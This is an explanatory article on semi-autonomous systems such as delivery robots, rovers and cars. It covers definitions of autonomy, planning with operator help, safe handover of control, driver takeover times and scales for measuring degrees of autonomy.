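# Semi-autonomous systems: degrees of autonomy and the effect of operator advice

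## What counts as a semi-autonomous system

A semi-autonomous system is a machine or computer program that can work alone under some conditions but may need human help to reach its assigned goals. Delivery robots, driverless cars, planetary rovers and software agents can all be semi-autonomous. The operator is the person responsible for helping, either on site or remotely. An intervention is a single act of help, such as opening a door, approving a maneuver, answering a question or taking the controls. Much of the research on these systems comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Operators' time is expensive, so it matters whether helping once can spare them from giving the same help again.

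*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives a small-scale example of this pattern, a simulated robot that carries packages between rooms on a university campus. The robot travels unsupervised across open ground. At crosswalks and doors, it may at first act only after a person approves the action; otherwise the person must perform it. Crosswalks can have no traffic, light traffic or heavy traffic. Some also have worse visibility than others, but the robot's model of the campus does not include this difference. Doors are blue, green or red, and the color affects whether the robot may open them, but the meaning of the colors varies by building and the robot does not know it at first. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) uses a later version of the campus that adds light, medium and heavy doors, some of which must be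 pushed and others pulled.

Robots of this general kind are in daily use. According to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026), Ohio State University uses 125 Avride robots, which made nearly 235,000 deliveries in the 2025–2026 academic year, typically about 1,500 a day. Starship, a competitor that pioneered campus delivery in 2019, advertises its robots as 99% autonomous in *Leading the world in autonomous delivery*. The meaning of that figure depends on whether it refers to deliveries, minutes or distance. If one delivery in a hundred needed an operator, a campus with 1,500 deliveries a day would have 15 that needed help.

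### Zilberstein's definition and the reasons for human help

Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, defined a semi-autonomous system as one that operates by itself in certain circumstances but "may require human intervention in order to achieve its assigned goals". Basich and colleagues use nearly the same words and add that the vast majority of autonomous systems under development are semi-autonomous. Zilberstein contrasts these systems with fully autonomous ones, though he finds no standard definition of full autonomy in AI. Roughly, a fully autonomous system can make and carry out a plan for its goals without human intervention, even when something unexpected happens.

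The words "may" and "assigned" both matter in his definition. Because of "may", a delivery robot that completes fifty errands without calling for help is still semi-autonomous if it could reach a door it cannot open on the next one. "Assigned" matters because people set the goals, and a machine that needs no help with a modest goal may need a lot of help with an ambitious one.

Zilberstein gives three reasons why a human might be able to help. One is that the operator may be better at observing or inferring what is going on. Zilberstein reports that Sebastian Thrun, who led the early work on Google's self-driving car, admitted that sensing and inference were not yet reliable enough for certain situations, such as a plastic bag blowing in front of the car, which it can ignore, or a police officer signaling traffic to stop, whom it must obey. In *Developing a Framework for Semi-Autonomous Control*,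 Ong, Seet and Sim describe an indoor robot that stops at a curtained doorway because it cannot determine from its sensors whether the way is clear. A person watching the camera feed sees that the robot can drive through.

The operator may also be able to do things that the system cannot, such as climbing stairs. Or the two may differ in how well they perform the same action, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it.

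The operator does not always have an advantage, though. A person who sees the street only through a robot's cameras can miss the same things the robot misses. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, a vice president of the delivery company Coco Robotics attributes a crash at a bus shelter partly to a remote operator's judgment. Muted light had made the shelter's glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and the operator chose to go around a post by way of the shelter.

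### States, actions, costs and policies

Planning researchers often describe such situations with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. A state describes everything relevant to the choice at one moment, such as "at the library door, door closed, package on board". An action is something the system can do in a state. Each action has a cost, in time, energy or money, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, so earlier events matter only if the state includes them. A policy is a rule that gives the system's action in each state.

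Basich and colleagues use a version with a start state and a goal state, the stochastic shortest path problem. Its solution is the policy with the lowest expected total cost of getting from start to goal. Under a policy π, the expected cost V of reaching the goal from a state s satisfies

V(s) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), with a = π(s),

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. At the goal, V is zero.

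Suppose the robot only has to get through a closed door, and each push takes one minute and opens the door half the time. If the robot keeps pushing, its expected time is V = 1 + 0.5V, or two minutes, which is better than a six-minute detour to another entrance. If the door is heavy and each push has only a one in ten chance of opening it, V = 1 + 0.9V, or ten minutes, and the detour is better. Pushing never opens a pull door, so if the building has no other entrance, no policy available to the robot reaches the goal.

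Each of Zilberstein's reasons concerns a different part of this model. When the operator perceives more than the robot, the relevant part is the state, because the robot's sensors leave several states possible. (A partially observable Markov decision process handles this by assigning each possible state a probability.) An operator who can pull a door adds an action, while one who is only better at pushing heavy doors changes the transition probabilities of an action the robot already has.

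### Planning with and without the operator

The robot at the heavy door did not include a person in its calculation. Zilberstein calls this a type I system. It models itself as the only actor in the world and plans without considering possible human interventions. Even if it detects that it cannot go on, it cannot work out whether the goal is still reachable with help. A type II system considers human actions as a means of reaching the goal and accounts for the uncertainty about them in its planning.

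If the operator can open any door, and a call counts as four minutes including the operator's own time, a type II planner calls for help at the heavy door. A type I planner still chooses the six-minute detour because its model does not include calling for help. At the pull door with no other entrance, the type I robot has no plan that works and can only stop or keep failing, while the type II robot can get through by calling the operator. The type II robot can also compare its options before setting out, and take a route without difficult doors if that adds less time than a call.

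Zilberstein's examples of type I are the Roomba, a household robot vacuum, and Curiosity, NASA's rover on Mars. The Roomba's plans never included having a person carry it to another floor. If Curiosity's wheels met high resistance, its software would stop the rover, report to Earth and wait. For certain irregularities, the rover entered a safe mode that kept the mission recoverable while engineers assessed the situation and made a new plan.

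Both descriptions date from 2015, and whether they fit a given machine today depends on its software. A vacuum that alerts its owner after getting stuck is still type I if the alert only reports the failure. To be type II, the Roomba in Zilberstein's sketch needs to do little more than text its owner asking to be moved to floor 2, as long as its plan includes the wait and the cleaning that follows. Curiosity fits type I a little awkwardly because its designers counted on engineers on Earth from the beginning, so the mission as a whole includes human help even though the rover's own planning leaves it out. The rover is type I as long as its onboard software only stops and waits, but it would no longer be if that software compared routes by the likely delay before engineers could respond.

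Type II planning requires a model of the operator. Zilberstein points out that no complete working model of human cognition exists, and that people improve with practice, need time to switch from other tasks, make mistakes and answer late. Basich and colleagues' delivery robot, a type II system, estimates how likely the operator is to approve, refuse or override an action, and where the robot will end up if the operator takes over. It revises these estimates with experience, and its planning also includes a penalty for involving the operator. The model leaves out the handover of control itself, which Zilberstein regards as a central difficulty, especially in a moving car.

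### Rival definitions from robotics

Roboticists often use the term differently. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I*, a glossary from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology and a working group of government agencies and contractors, treats semi-autonomous as one of four modes of operation. The others are fully autonomous operation, teleoperation and remote control. In semi-autonomous mode, the operator, the machine or both plan and conduct the mission, with various levels of interaction, and the machine can operate autonomously between interactions.

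A mode describes how a machine is running on one occasion, whereas Zilberstein's definition also covers what might happen on other occasions. On an errand with no doors or crossings, the delivery robot runs in NIST's fully autonomous mode, which requires only that it accomplish its mission "within a defined scope" and without intervention while adapting to conditions. Zilberstein would still call the robot semi-autonomous, because it may need human help on another errand. The two also use "intervention" differently. NIST reserves the word for unanticipated human input into behavior that normally needs none, so a routine approval at every red door would count only as an interaction. The broader sense, which includes routine approvals, is more useful for measuring operators' hours, since those approvals take up a person's attention too.

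Ong and his co-authors treat semi-autonomy as a relation between human and robot. They describe semi-autonomous control as consisting of sharing and trading. In sharing, both act at once, and their actions can reinforce or interfere with each other. In trading, one has full control at a time, and control passes back and forth. Sharing and trading always take place with respect to a task. The human and robot can also help each other. The robot may take over from a person who is failing at a task, or veto a command that would cause an accident. Zilberstein's definition mentions only help from the human to the system.

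Ong and colleagues list robot vacuums among fully autonomous robots, but Zilberstein disagrees. A vacuum told to clean a particular area works independently while a human monitors it. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of goal, since a vacuum that can finish one room without help cannot finish a house with stairs. But Zilberstein's Roomba can also get trapped in a tight corner of a single room, which counts against calling it fully autonomous unless the floor is very tidy.

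Both usages are still current. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) quotes a definition close to NIST's, in which the robot and operator plan and conduct the task together. He notes that no framework for types or levels of autonomy is universally adopted, and advises authors to be clear about which one they are using.

### Borderline cases

In NIST's remote control mode, the operator watches the machine directly and steers it continuously, and the machine takes no initiative. Zilberstein's definition excludes such a machine because it does not operate alone under any conditions. The definition does not exclude a delivery robot that a distant operator steers through one doorway, because the robot makes the rest of the journey by itself. Some teleoperated robots are harder to classify. NIST's teleoperation mode includes operators who continuously assign small goals,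 such as the next lamppost along the path, and a robot that finds its own way to each lamppost operates alone for some seconds at a time. Neither definition sets a minimum duration for operating alone, so the difference between teleoperation and semi-autonomy is one of degree.

In a car that brakes by itself only in emergencies, the usual roles are reversed, with the human driving and the machine stepping in when the human errs. Zilberstein describes such accident-prevention systems as a special type of semi-autonomous system but sets them aside because they take control only momentarily and in exceptional danger. He is interested in systems for which handing over control is the norm. His formal definition has no condition on how often control changes hands, so this exclusion is a choice about the scope of his paper.

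Writers on cars also classify such features differently. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) counts a single autonomous feature, such as braking, as enough for Level 1 autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a five-level driving scale on which the human is driving from level 0 to level 2, even with automatic braking switched on. Stating the goal removes most of the conflict. A car with emergency braking is not semi-autonomous with respect to an ordinary trip, because it can do no part of the trip by itself, but its braking system needs no help from the driver to prevent a collision in the next second. The car fits more easily into the framework of Ong and his co-authors, as a machine that corrects a human's actions.

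**A robot that needs only repairs.** Zilberstein's examples of why a Roomba might need a person include a sensor failure that calls for a technician. If needing repairs were enough, every machine would be semi-autonomous, since all of them eventually break. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) classes fuel, maintenance and, at times, the cooperation of other agents as operating conditions, which are prerequisites for pursuing a goal. An agent that needs them remains autonomous so long as it takes steps to restore them. NIST similarly distinguishes the operator, who deals with a robot's difficulties in the physical world, from the mechanic, who deals with faults in its hardware or software.

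Neither distinction fully settles the matter, because a fault can occur in the middle of a task. If a delivery robot's sensor fails halfway across campus and the package stays there until someone comes, the robot has needed human help to reach its assigned goal, whatever the helper's role. Servicing the same robot overnight, between errands, interrupts no delivery. The time span of the goal therefore matters. A robot may need no repair to deliver one package, but it will almost certainly need some to deliver packages for a year.

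**Autonomy limited by law.** Zilberstein reports that in 2015 Google's car could complete an entire trip by itself, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles required a steering wheel, brake pedals and a test driver capable of taking over at any time. Whether this car counts as semi-autonomous depends on which wording of his definition is used. The informal version covers systems that "cannot always complete an entire task on their own", which describes a lack of ability and would exclude a car restricted only by law. The formal version covers systems that may *require* intervention, which would include the car because a requirement can come from a law as well as from a technical limit.

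Even on the formal version, the California rule is an imperfect example, since a test driver who never touches the wheel does not intervene. A clearer example is a rule that a delivery robot must obtain approval before each crossing. Basich and colleagues build such rules into their model, which lists the permitted forms of human involvement for every combination of state and action. These limits can be technical, legal or ethical, and the planner considers only policies that respect them. It therefore treats a crossing that requires approval the same way as a door that requires a human hand, because in both cases the robot has no permitted way to proceed without the operator. It makes sense to call both robots semi-autonomous, provided that the assigned goal is to deliver the package within the rules. Engineers can remove the need for help with the door by building a better arm, but the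 need for approval remains until the rule is changed.

### Machine, task, rules and operator

Whether a system needs help therefore depends on the combination of its abilities, its permissions and its task. For example, a delivery robot may reach a door that it can't pull open and has no permission to open. An arm that can pull would remove the physical obstacle, and standing permission would remove the legal one. An errand to a different building would remove both without any change to the robot or the rules.

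Capability is a poor guide to whether a system is semi-autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats a software agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. Developers can make a capable agent pause regularly for its user's feedback, and can let a weaker one run by itself on a simple, well-defined task. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for machines. A narrowly specialized machine may need little intervention even though it has little ability to generalize, and people may deliberately keep a sophisticated one under heavy supervision.

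Some exchanges with a person also reflect no shortcoming in the system. *GIScience in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on software that carries out geographic analysis, sorts human corrections by their cause. A correction counts as ordinary interaction if the software went wrong because someone gave it incomplete or inaccurate context, and as intervention if it had all the necessary context but failed through its own technical limits. By this standard, a delivery robot that asks which of two offices a package is meant for is engaged in ordinary interaction, while one that has the room number but cannot find the room needs intervention. The distinction is useful for diagnosis but does not reduce the operator's work, since the robot needs an answer in both cases before it can deliver the package.

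A system's competence also depends on what its operator believes. Basich and his co-authors define competence as the least costly form of human involvement in a situation, given how the operator actually responds, and they stress that it measures the human and the machine together. If the operator wrongly believes that the robot will jam in green doors and refuses every request to open one, the robot will keep needing help at green doors that it could have opened from the first day.

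## Staying safe until the operator responds

A delivery robot that cannot open a green door usually loses only time while it waits for its operator, but a Mars rover that waits too long may run out of power, and a car on a motorway travels about 33 meters for every second its driver takes to look up. In Zilberstein's terms, a semi-autonomous system is in a live state if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, as a robot in front of a pull door can however long it stands there. The system is in a dead end if it cannot reach the goal even with help, for example because it has rolled into a canal with its package.

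A live state can still be dangerous. A robot that stops in the middle of a crosswalk is in a live state by the definition, because it can still deliver its package once somebody moves the robot. Zilberstein uses "live" and "safe" almost interchangeably, which works only if the goal covers everything the designers want to protect, including the people nearby.

A type I system, which plans without considering people, cannot guarantee by its own reasoning that it will stay live, but its designers may be able to show that it will. The designers of a Mars rover, for example, design its safe mode to keep the battery charged and the rover in contact with the control center.

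### Strong and weak systems

Zilberstein calls a type II system strong if it always stays in a live state, and weak otherwise. Which label a system gets depends on the model of how people behave, so the same system can get different labels under different models. He assumes that the operator acts eventually, and adds that a realistic model will probably include delays and mistakes.

Suppose a rover uses 2 units of energy for every hour it waits in the shade, and needs another 20 units, once it has an answer, to drive back into sunlight and recharge. If the operator always answers within D hours, the rover must begin its wait with at least

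B = 2D + 20

units. With a limit of 24 hours, B is 68. The rover now has 80 units and is considering a drive to a rocky patch where it may have to ask for instructions. The drive costs 15 units, so it would arrive with 65, three too few, and it has to recharge first. If its designers had assumed answers within 20 hours, B would be 60 and the rover would leave at once. Should the answer then take 24 hours after all, the rover would have 17 units left and could not get back to the sun.

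This rover could run out of power before the operator answers, even if an answer is certain to come eventually. If the operator has a 20% chance of answering in each hour, the average wait is five hours, but there is no upper limit. With 65 units the rover can wait 22 full hours, and the chance of still having no answer by then is 0.8²², or about 0.7%. A bigger battery reduces that chance but cannot eliminate it. Under this model the rover is strong only if waiting doesn't drain its battery, for instance because it stops where its solar panels supply at least as much power as it uses.

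The operator's answer may also be wrong. An operator who misreads the battery level might order a drive that leaves the rover stranded, and Zilberstein suggests that a strong system could override human actions that lead to dead ends. By contrast, Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, consider it unsafe to let a car's automatic controller override the driver, especially since nobody can fully model the environment. Whether an override is a good idea depends on how well the system can predict what will happen. A rover can predict the effect of a drive on its battery fairly well, but it is much harder for a car to predict what everyone on a street will do.

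### Safety first, cost second

If a planner has time to work out what to do in every state it might reach, it can find the dead ends in advance and avoid them. Many real problems have too many states for that, so the system must start acting on a partial plan. Zilberstein proposes that the planner first look for actions that keep the system in a live state, and only among those look for the most efficient way to the goal. He hypothesizes that a fairly small plan can often cover everything needed for safety, even if it does not yet extend to the goal. The rover's plan would need to include a way to wait or return to sunlight from every place it might reach this afternoon, but not yet a route to the rock it has to sample next week.

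Planners call this a lexicographic order because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are equal. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, developed a planning algorithm for such orders and tested it on a semi-autonomous driving problem. *Multi-Objective MDPs* points out that a strict order can be too rigid, since it rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large saving. The algorithm therefore allows slack, a stated amount by which the planner may fall short of the best value on one objective to do better on the next.

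Suppose the rover has three routes. The first is certain to keep it live and takes 40 hours, the second keeps it live with probability 0.999 and takes 10 hours, and the third keeps it live with probability 0.95 and takes 8 hours. A strict order selects the 40-hour route. With slack of 0.002, the planner selects the 10-hour route, and it would reject the third however much time that route saved. The risk on the 10-hour route is small for one trip, but a rover that took it on a thousand trips would have about a 63% chance of reaching a dead end on one of them. A system that plans with slack is also not strong in Zilberstein's sense, because it does not always stay live.

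### What happens during a transfer of control

The rover's operator can send an answer and leave the driving to the rover. In a car, the person often has to take over the driving itself, and the attempt to hand over can fail. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, built this possibility into the planning model. Each state records who is in control as well as where the car is, and each action has two parts, the driving action and the controller that should be in charge next. When the current controller a takes driving action x and requests a different controller â, the probability of arriving in state s′ with a′ in control is

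T(s, x, s′) × ρ(s, a, â, a′),

where T describes how well a drives and ρ describes how the attempted transfer turns out. The current controller keeps driving while the attempt is under way. If it requests no change, it stays in control.

The model also specifies who is capable of driving on each road. In the model, the human is capable on every road, but the car is capable only on certain roads, such as well-mapped ones. A state is live if whoever is in control is capable of driving there, so the car enters a dead end when it drives itself onto a road it cannot handle. Treating the human as always capable is optimistic, because a driver who has just put down a book may not be ready to drive the moment they take the wheel.

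To obtain ρ, Wray and his co-authors model the seconds of the handover separately. This smaller model tracks the time remaining, the last message the car sent and the driver's condition, which the car can only estimate from noisy sensors. The car chooses which messages to send and can make them increasingly persistent, taking the driver's annoyance into account. If the driver still does not respond, the car can abort the transfer and pull over. The route planner then uses these results when it compares roads.

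Suppose one route takes 20 minutes but includes a stretch that the driver must handle, and another takes 24 minutes but the car can drive all of it. If the handover fails, the car waits 15 minutes at the roadside. With an attentive driver who fails to respond 5% of the time, the shorter route takes 20.75 minutes on average, so it is the better choice. With a busy driver who fails to respond 40% of the time, the shorter route takes 26 minutes on average, so the car should take the longer one. According to the abstract of the full version, Wray and colleagues tested their model on road data from ten cities and found benefits from collaboration between car and human.

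An earlier model shows why the robot must ask for help before the handover is due. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2010), the operator's attention has several levels and can rise only one level at a time. The operator can take control only at the highest level, although control can return to the robot at any moment. A robot whose operator is three levels below the top must therefore start asking at least three steps before it reaches difficult ground. The model also includes the chance that the operator refuses or is too busy. The researchers tested it on a real robot, which drove itself in open areas and asked for help in cluttered ones.

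### How early a controller must warn

Li and colleagues wanted a controller that is mostly automatic, asks for a human only occasionally, and comes with a mathematical guarantee. They took as their starting point a 2013 policy statement by the U.S. road safety regulator on cars whose drivers may stop watching the road but must be available with "sufficiently comfortable transition time". From it they derived four criteria:

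- *Monitoring*: the controller decides whether it needs a human from past and current information, without relying on predictions.
- *Minimally intervening*: it keeps down a combined cost, which reflects how likely a failure is after the warning and how long the human has to stay in control.
- *Prescient*: it warns at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the human's response time and can differ between drivers.
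- *Conditionally correct*: it operates correctly until it warns, and for the next T − 1 steps as well.

If one step lasts half a second and a driver needs ten seconds to respond, T is 20. The car must then warn the driver 20 steps ahead and keep driving correctly for the next 19.

Their algorithm starts from a formal specification, such as "never collide, and always keep the car in front in view". If some controller can satisfy it whatever other road users do, the algorithm produces that controller and no human is necessary. Otherwise, it computes a counterstrategy, the moves by which the surroundings could force a failure, and represents them as a graph. It removes every point less than T steps from a failure, since a warning there would come too late. In the remaining graph, it looks for the lowest-weight set of moves that cuts all paths from the start to a failure. The system warns the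 operator when the surroundings make one of those moves.

In the paper's example, car A must follow car B but can see only two squares ahead, and car C can get between them and block A's view. With T set to one step, the algorithm found three combinations of moves by B and C that should trigger a warning. Some warnings will be unnecessary, because C's driver may not intend to block anyone. A larger T tends to produce more unnecessary warnings, because the controller must react earlier, when other drivers have more chances to avoid the failure.

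The guarantee covers the period up to the handover and assumes that the driver takes over in time. If the driver is asleep, the guarantee ends after T − 1 steps, and the controller has no fallback such as pulling over. Li and colleagues also left the return of control largely to future work, suggesting only that the controller could keep monitoring and signal when it is ready to drive again.

Some cars on the road fall far short of the third criterion. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations beyond the limits of their automation. On average, one vehicle issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before it drifted out of its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The paper gives an average reaction time of about 2.72 seconds, so a typical driver relying on the request would have responded more than two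 seconds too late.

### Advice from the system to the operator

A system can also reduce the danger by telling people what to avoid. *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (Tumova and Dimarogonas, 2015) examines cases where the machine cannot guarantee safety by itself. In its factory example, a human and a robot assemble products from pieces A, B and C, and safety requires that they never work with the same B at once. The robot can avoid reaching for a piece that the human holds, but it can only advise the human not to reach for a piece that it holds. If the human complies, both are safe. Assigning each a fixed set of pieces would also be safe but would leave the human far less choice. Likewise, telling pedestrians not to cross when a car is close is much less limiting than telling them never to cross.

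Tumova and Dimarogonas model the situation as a game in which machine and human take turns. They work backward from the unsafe states and mark a state as losing if every available move from it leads to a losing state. The basic adviser then forbids each human input that leads into a losing state. If the starting state is losing, no advice can guarantee safety. To compare advisers, they count how many inputs each one forbids per human turn, averaged over a long run in the worst case.

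Forbidding more than necessary can sometimes give the human more freedom. In one of their examples, an extra prohibition at the beginning steers the human away from a region where two inputs would be forbidden on every turn. This prohibition is soft advice, which the human can ignore without causing an accident. If the human ignores it, the system switches to another adviser, which may be stricter. For the rover, "do not enter the shaded valley" could be soft advice, because the rover can operate there as long as the engineers avoid a long list of commands. "Do not drive on with the battery this low" would be hard advice, because ignoring it leads to a dead end.

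If the human ignores hard advice, the system has to stop immediately. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, because by then the game has reached a state from which no move can avoid an unsafe state. An emergency stop can help only if it is not one of the moves in the model. The work is also purely theoretical and does not address how the machine should convey its advice. A pedestrian who does not see or understand the warning cannot follow it.

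### How long people take to respond

The guarantees above depend on an assumed human response time, and measured times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated cars and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, so results from driving simulators may not carry over directly to real cars.

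Response times also have a long tail, so a warning that suits the average driver leaves many others too little time. They also depend on traffic and the type of signal. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. In another, people watching a video responded in 2.42 seconds to a visual signal and in 1.95 to one that combined light, sound and vibration.

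A driver who has just touched the controls has only begun to regain awareness of the traffic. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people watched traffic videos of different lengths and then reproduced the positions of the cars on a three-lane road. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to do this, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds. The paper also cites studies in which drivers took around 8 seconds to become aware of hidden or developing hazards, and around 12 to feel safe enough to take over in a simulator. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 meters in 2.72 seconds and almost 670 in 20. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, which would make T far too small if the driver has to understand the traffic first.

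Current experiments often allow less time than that. *Highly automated driving* gave participants 8 seconds to regain control, and *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) gave 37 people warnings of 4, 8 or 12 seconds. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* used 5 seconds, on the grounds that this is enough to start a response without encouraging too much reliance on the automation. Starting a response is a low standard, because the driver must also choose the right one.

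A longer warning helps drivers, up to a point. The studies in Liang and colleagues' review suggest warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. If the warning comes very early, drivers may take it for a false alarm. Liang and her colleagues therefore propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the average buffer implied by the recommended warnings was 6 seconds. The warning's content also matters. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites findings that people respond faster if the signal indicates what to do, and have better awareness if it includes information about the hazard.

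Drivers who have just woken can take over quickly and still drive badly. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) let 24 people nap in a driving simulator for up to 20, 40 or 60 minutes after a short night's sleep, and gave them 30 seconds to take over. After waking from deeper sleep, they made more driving errors than when they had been awake, but their takeover times did not increase significantly. Their brain activity still resembled sleep while their hearts beat faster, which the researchers tentatively attribute to stress. A car that checks only whether the driver has pressed the takeover button would record these handovers as successful.

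Handovers outside the laboratory also happen at bad moments. Drivers interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) described cars returning control as a turn approached, when someone relying on the automation may not have been watching the road. Others had accidentally switched the automation off by barely touching the brake pedal. The model of Wray and colleagues doesn't cover accidental handovers, because it assumes that control never changes hands without a request.

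### When stopping is dangerous

Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always abort a handover safely by pulling over. The car needs this option to stay in a live state when the driver does not respond. In the experiment by Tomzig and colleagues, the simulated car stopped after 30 seconds on a straight rural road with no other traffic. The same stop in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway could cause a collision. Zilberstein notes that handing over control can also be dangerous in fairly dense traffic or where pedestrians may suddenly appear.

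One solution is to ask for help while stopping is still safe. Suppose a car can drive itself through a two-kilometer tunnel but not on the road beyond it, and the last place to stop is a lay-by before the entrance. At 72 km/h the tunnel takes 100 seconds. A request 20 seconds before the exit would give most drivers enough time, but if the driver did not respond, the car would have no good option left. If the car asks before the lay-by, it can wait there for a response. The driver must then either take over early or stay alert through the tunnel, so this requires more human attention than strictly necessary. That conflicts with Li and colleagues' second criterion, but the early request is preferred because the ordering puts safety first.

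Remote operation often follows the same order. In the procedure experts described for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the remote operator receives a notification, connects to the vehicle, assesses the situation, and can take over once the vehicle has reached a safe state. This gives the operator time to understand the scene if the vehicle has somewhere safe to stop.

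An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so someone must be fit to fly it before the autopilot reaches its limits. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots stay off duty for 15 to 20 minutes after a nap. Tomzig and colleagues describe a 2011 Air Canada flight on which a first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed. Investigators identified the grogginess that follows sleep as the main cause. A warning of a few seconds does not give a napping pilot enough time to recover, so the crew has to plan the recovery time in advance.

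Software agents can face the same problem without any physical danger. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes transfer-of-control rules to decide when such agents should act, ask or return control, with models that include whether an action is reversible and whether a person is available. An agent that pauses halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable until someone answers. It should ask before it starts, or make sure it can finish or undo the move without help.

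## What the degree of autonomy is a degree of

"More autonomous" can refer to at least four differences between systems. For example, a car that asks its driver for help before a tunnel will make some unnecessary requests. Judged by how often it asks, it is less autonomous than a car that waits until the tunnel exit to ask, though both may be able to drive the same roads. Similarly, a delivery robot can gain in any one of the four while the other three stay the same.

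Suppose the robot carries letters, works only in dry weather, and calls its operator on two errands in ten because a door is too heavy for it to push open.

- *Less help*: A stronger motor lets it open half of those doors, so it calls on one errand in ten.
- *More varied conditions*: Waterproof sensors let it work in the rain too. It still calls on two errands in ten.
- *More goals*: A bigger compartment lets it collect library books as well as deliver letters. It still stays indoors when it rains, and it calls as often as before.
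- *More authority*: The university used to require approval before the robot opened a laboratory door, and now drops the rule. The laboratory doors are all too heavy for the robot, so the operator still has to come to each one.

Goals and conditions describe the robot's capability, which is what it can do. Its independence is how little help it needs, and its authority is what it may do without asking. These often change together, but not always. If the robot can already cross a road safely and only a rule makes it ask first, dropping the rule immediately reduces the number of calls without changing the robot. Someone who sees only the number of calls might conclude that the robot had improved.

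### From ten levels to four scales

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from work on underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, including what they already called "semiautonomous systems". In the usual summary of their ten levels, the computer:

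1. offers no help, so the human decides and does everything;
2. offers a full set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the human approves;
6. gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts;
7. acts, then always informs the human;
8. acts, and informs the human only if asked;
9. acts, and informs the human only if it decides to;
10. decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

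At a crosswalk, a robot on level 5 waits for approval before crossing. On level 6 it might set off after ten seconds unless someone objects, and on level 7 it crosses and then reports that it did. From level 7 to level 9, only the robot's reporting changes. The scale doesn't measure skill, so a robot that misjudges half the gaps in traffic could run on a higher level than one that judges them all correctly.

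Sheridan later helped to revise the scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) was written to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own levels, from fully manual to fully automatic.

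The campus robot at a crosswalk is highly automated in three of the four functions. It watches the road with its own sensors, classifies the traffic as light or heavy, and drives itself across, but a person decides whether it goes. Another robot might decide for itself when to cross, based on a person's description of the traffic. The first robot is more automated than the second in analysis but less in decision, so the model gives no overall ranking of the two. A designer can manage without one, because the four settings show what work remains for the operator.

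### Goals multiplied by uncertainties

*Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* defines autonomy relative to a set of goals, G, and a set of uncertainties, U, such as gusts of wind, steep roads or a cold engine. A system is autonomous with respect to G under U if it can achieve every goal in G in the presence of every uncertainty in U, without external intervention. The definition therefore includes the difficulty of the job, which a scale of human involvement can leave out. Antsaklis compares "autonomous" with "optimal", a word that means little until someone states the criterion and the constraints. An airport train and a city car both carry passengers, but the train faces far less uncertainty because it runs on rails that people are unlikely to cross. The definition doesn't consider how a system achieves its goals, so advanced sensors or machine learning don't in themselves make it more autonomous.

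The degree of autonomy L is then

L = M<sub>G</sub> × M<sub>U</sub>,

where M<sub>G</sub> measures the set of goals and M<sub>U</sub> measures the set of uncertainties under which the system attains them. The first should reflect the number, importance and complexity of the goals, and the second the number, size and frequency of the uncertainties. Antsaklis suggests entropy, a standard mathematical measure of uncertainty, for M<sub>U</sub>, but he gives no rule for weighing a goal's importance against its complexity.

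Without such a rule, the choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose robot A does four kinds of errand in two kinds of weather, and robot B does two kinds of errand in five kinds of weather. If every kind of errand and weather counts as one, A scores 8 and B scores 10. If two of A's errands are medicine deliveries and count double, A's errands total 6 instead of 4, which raises its score to 12, above B's.

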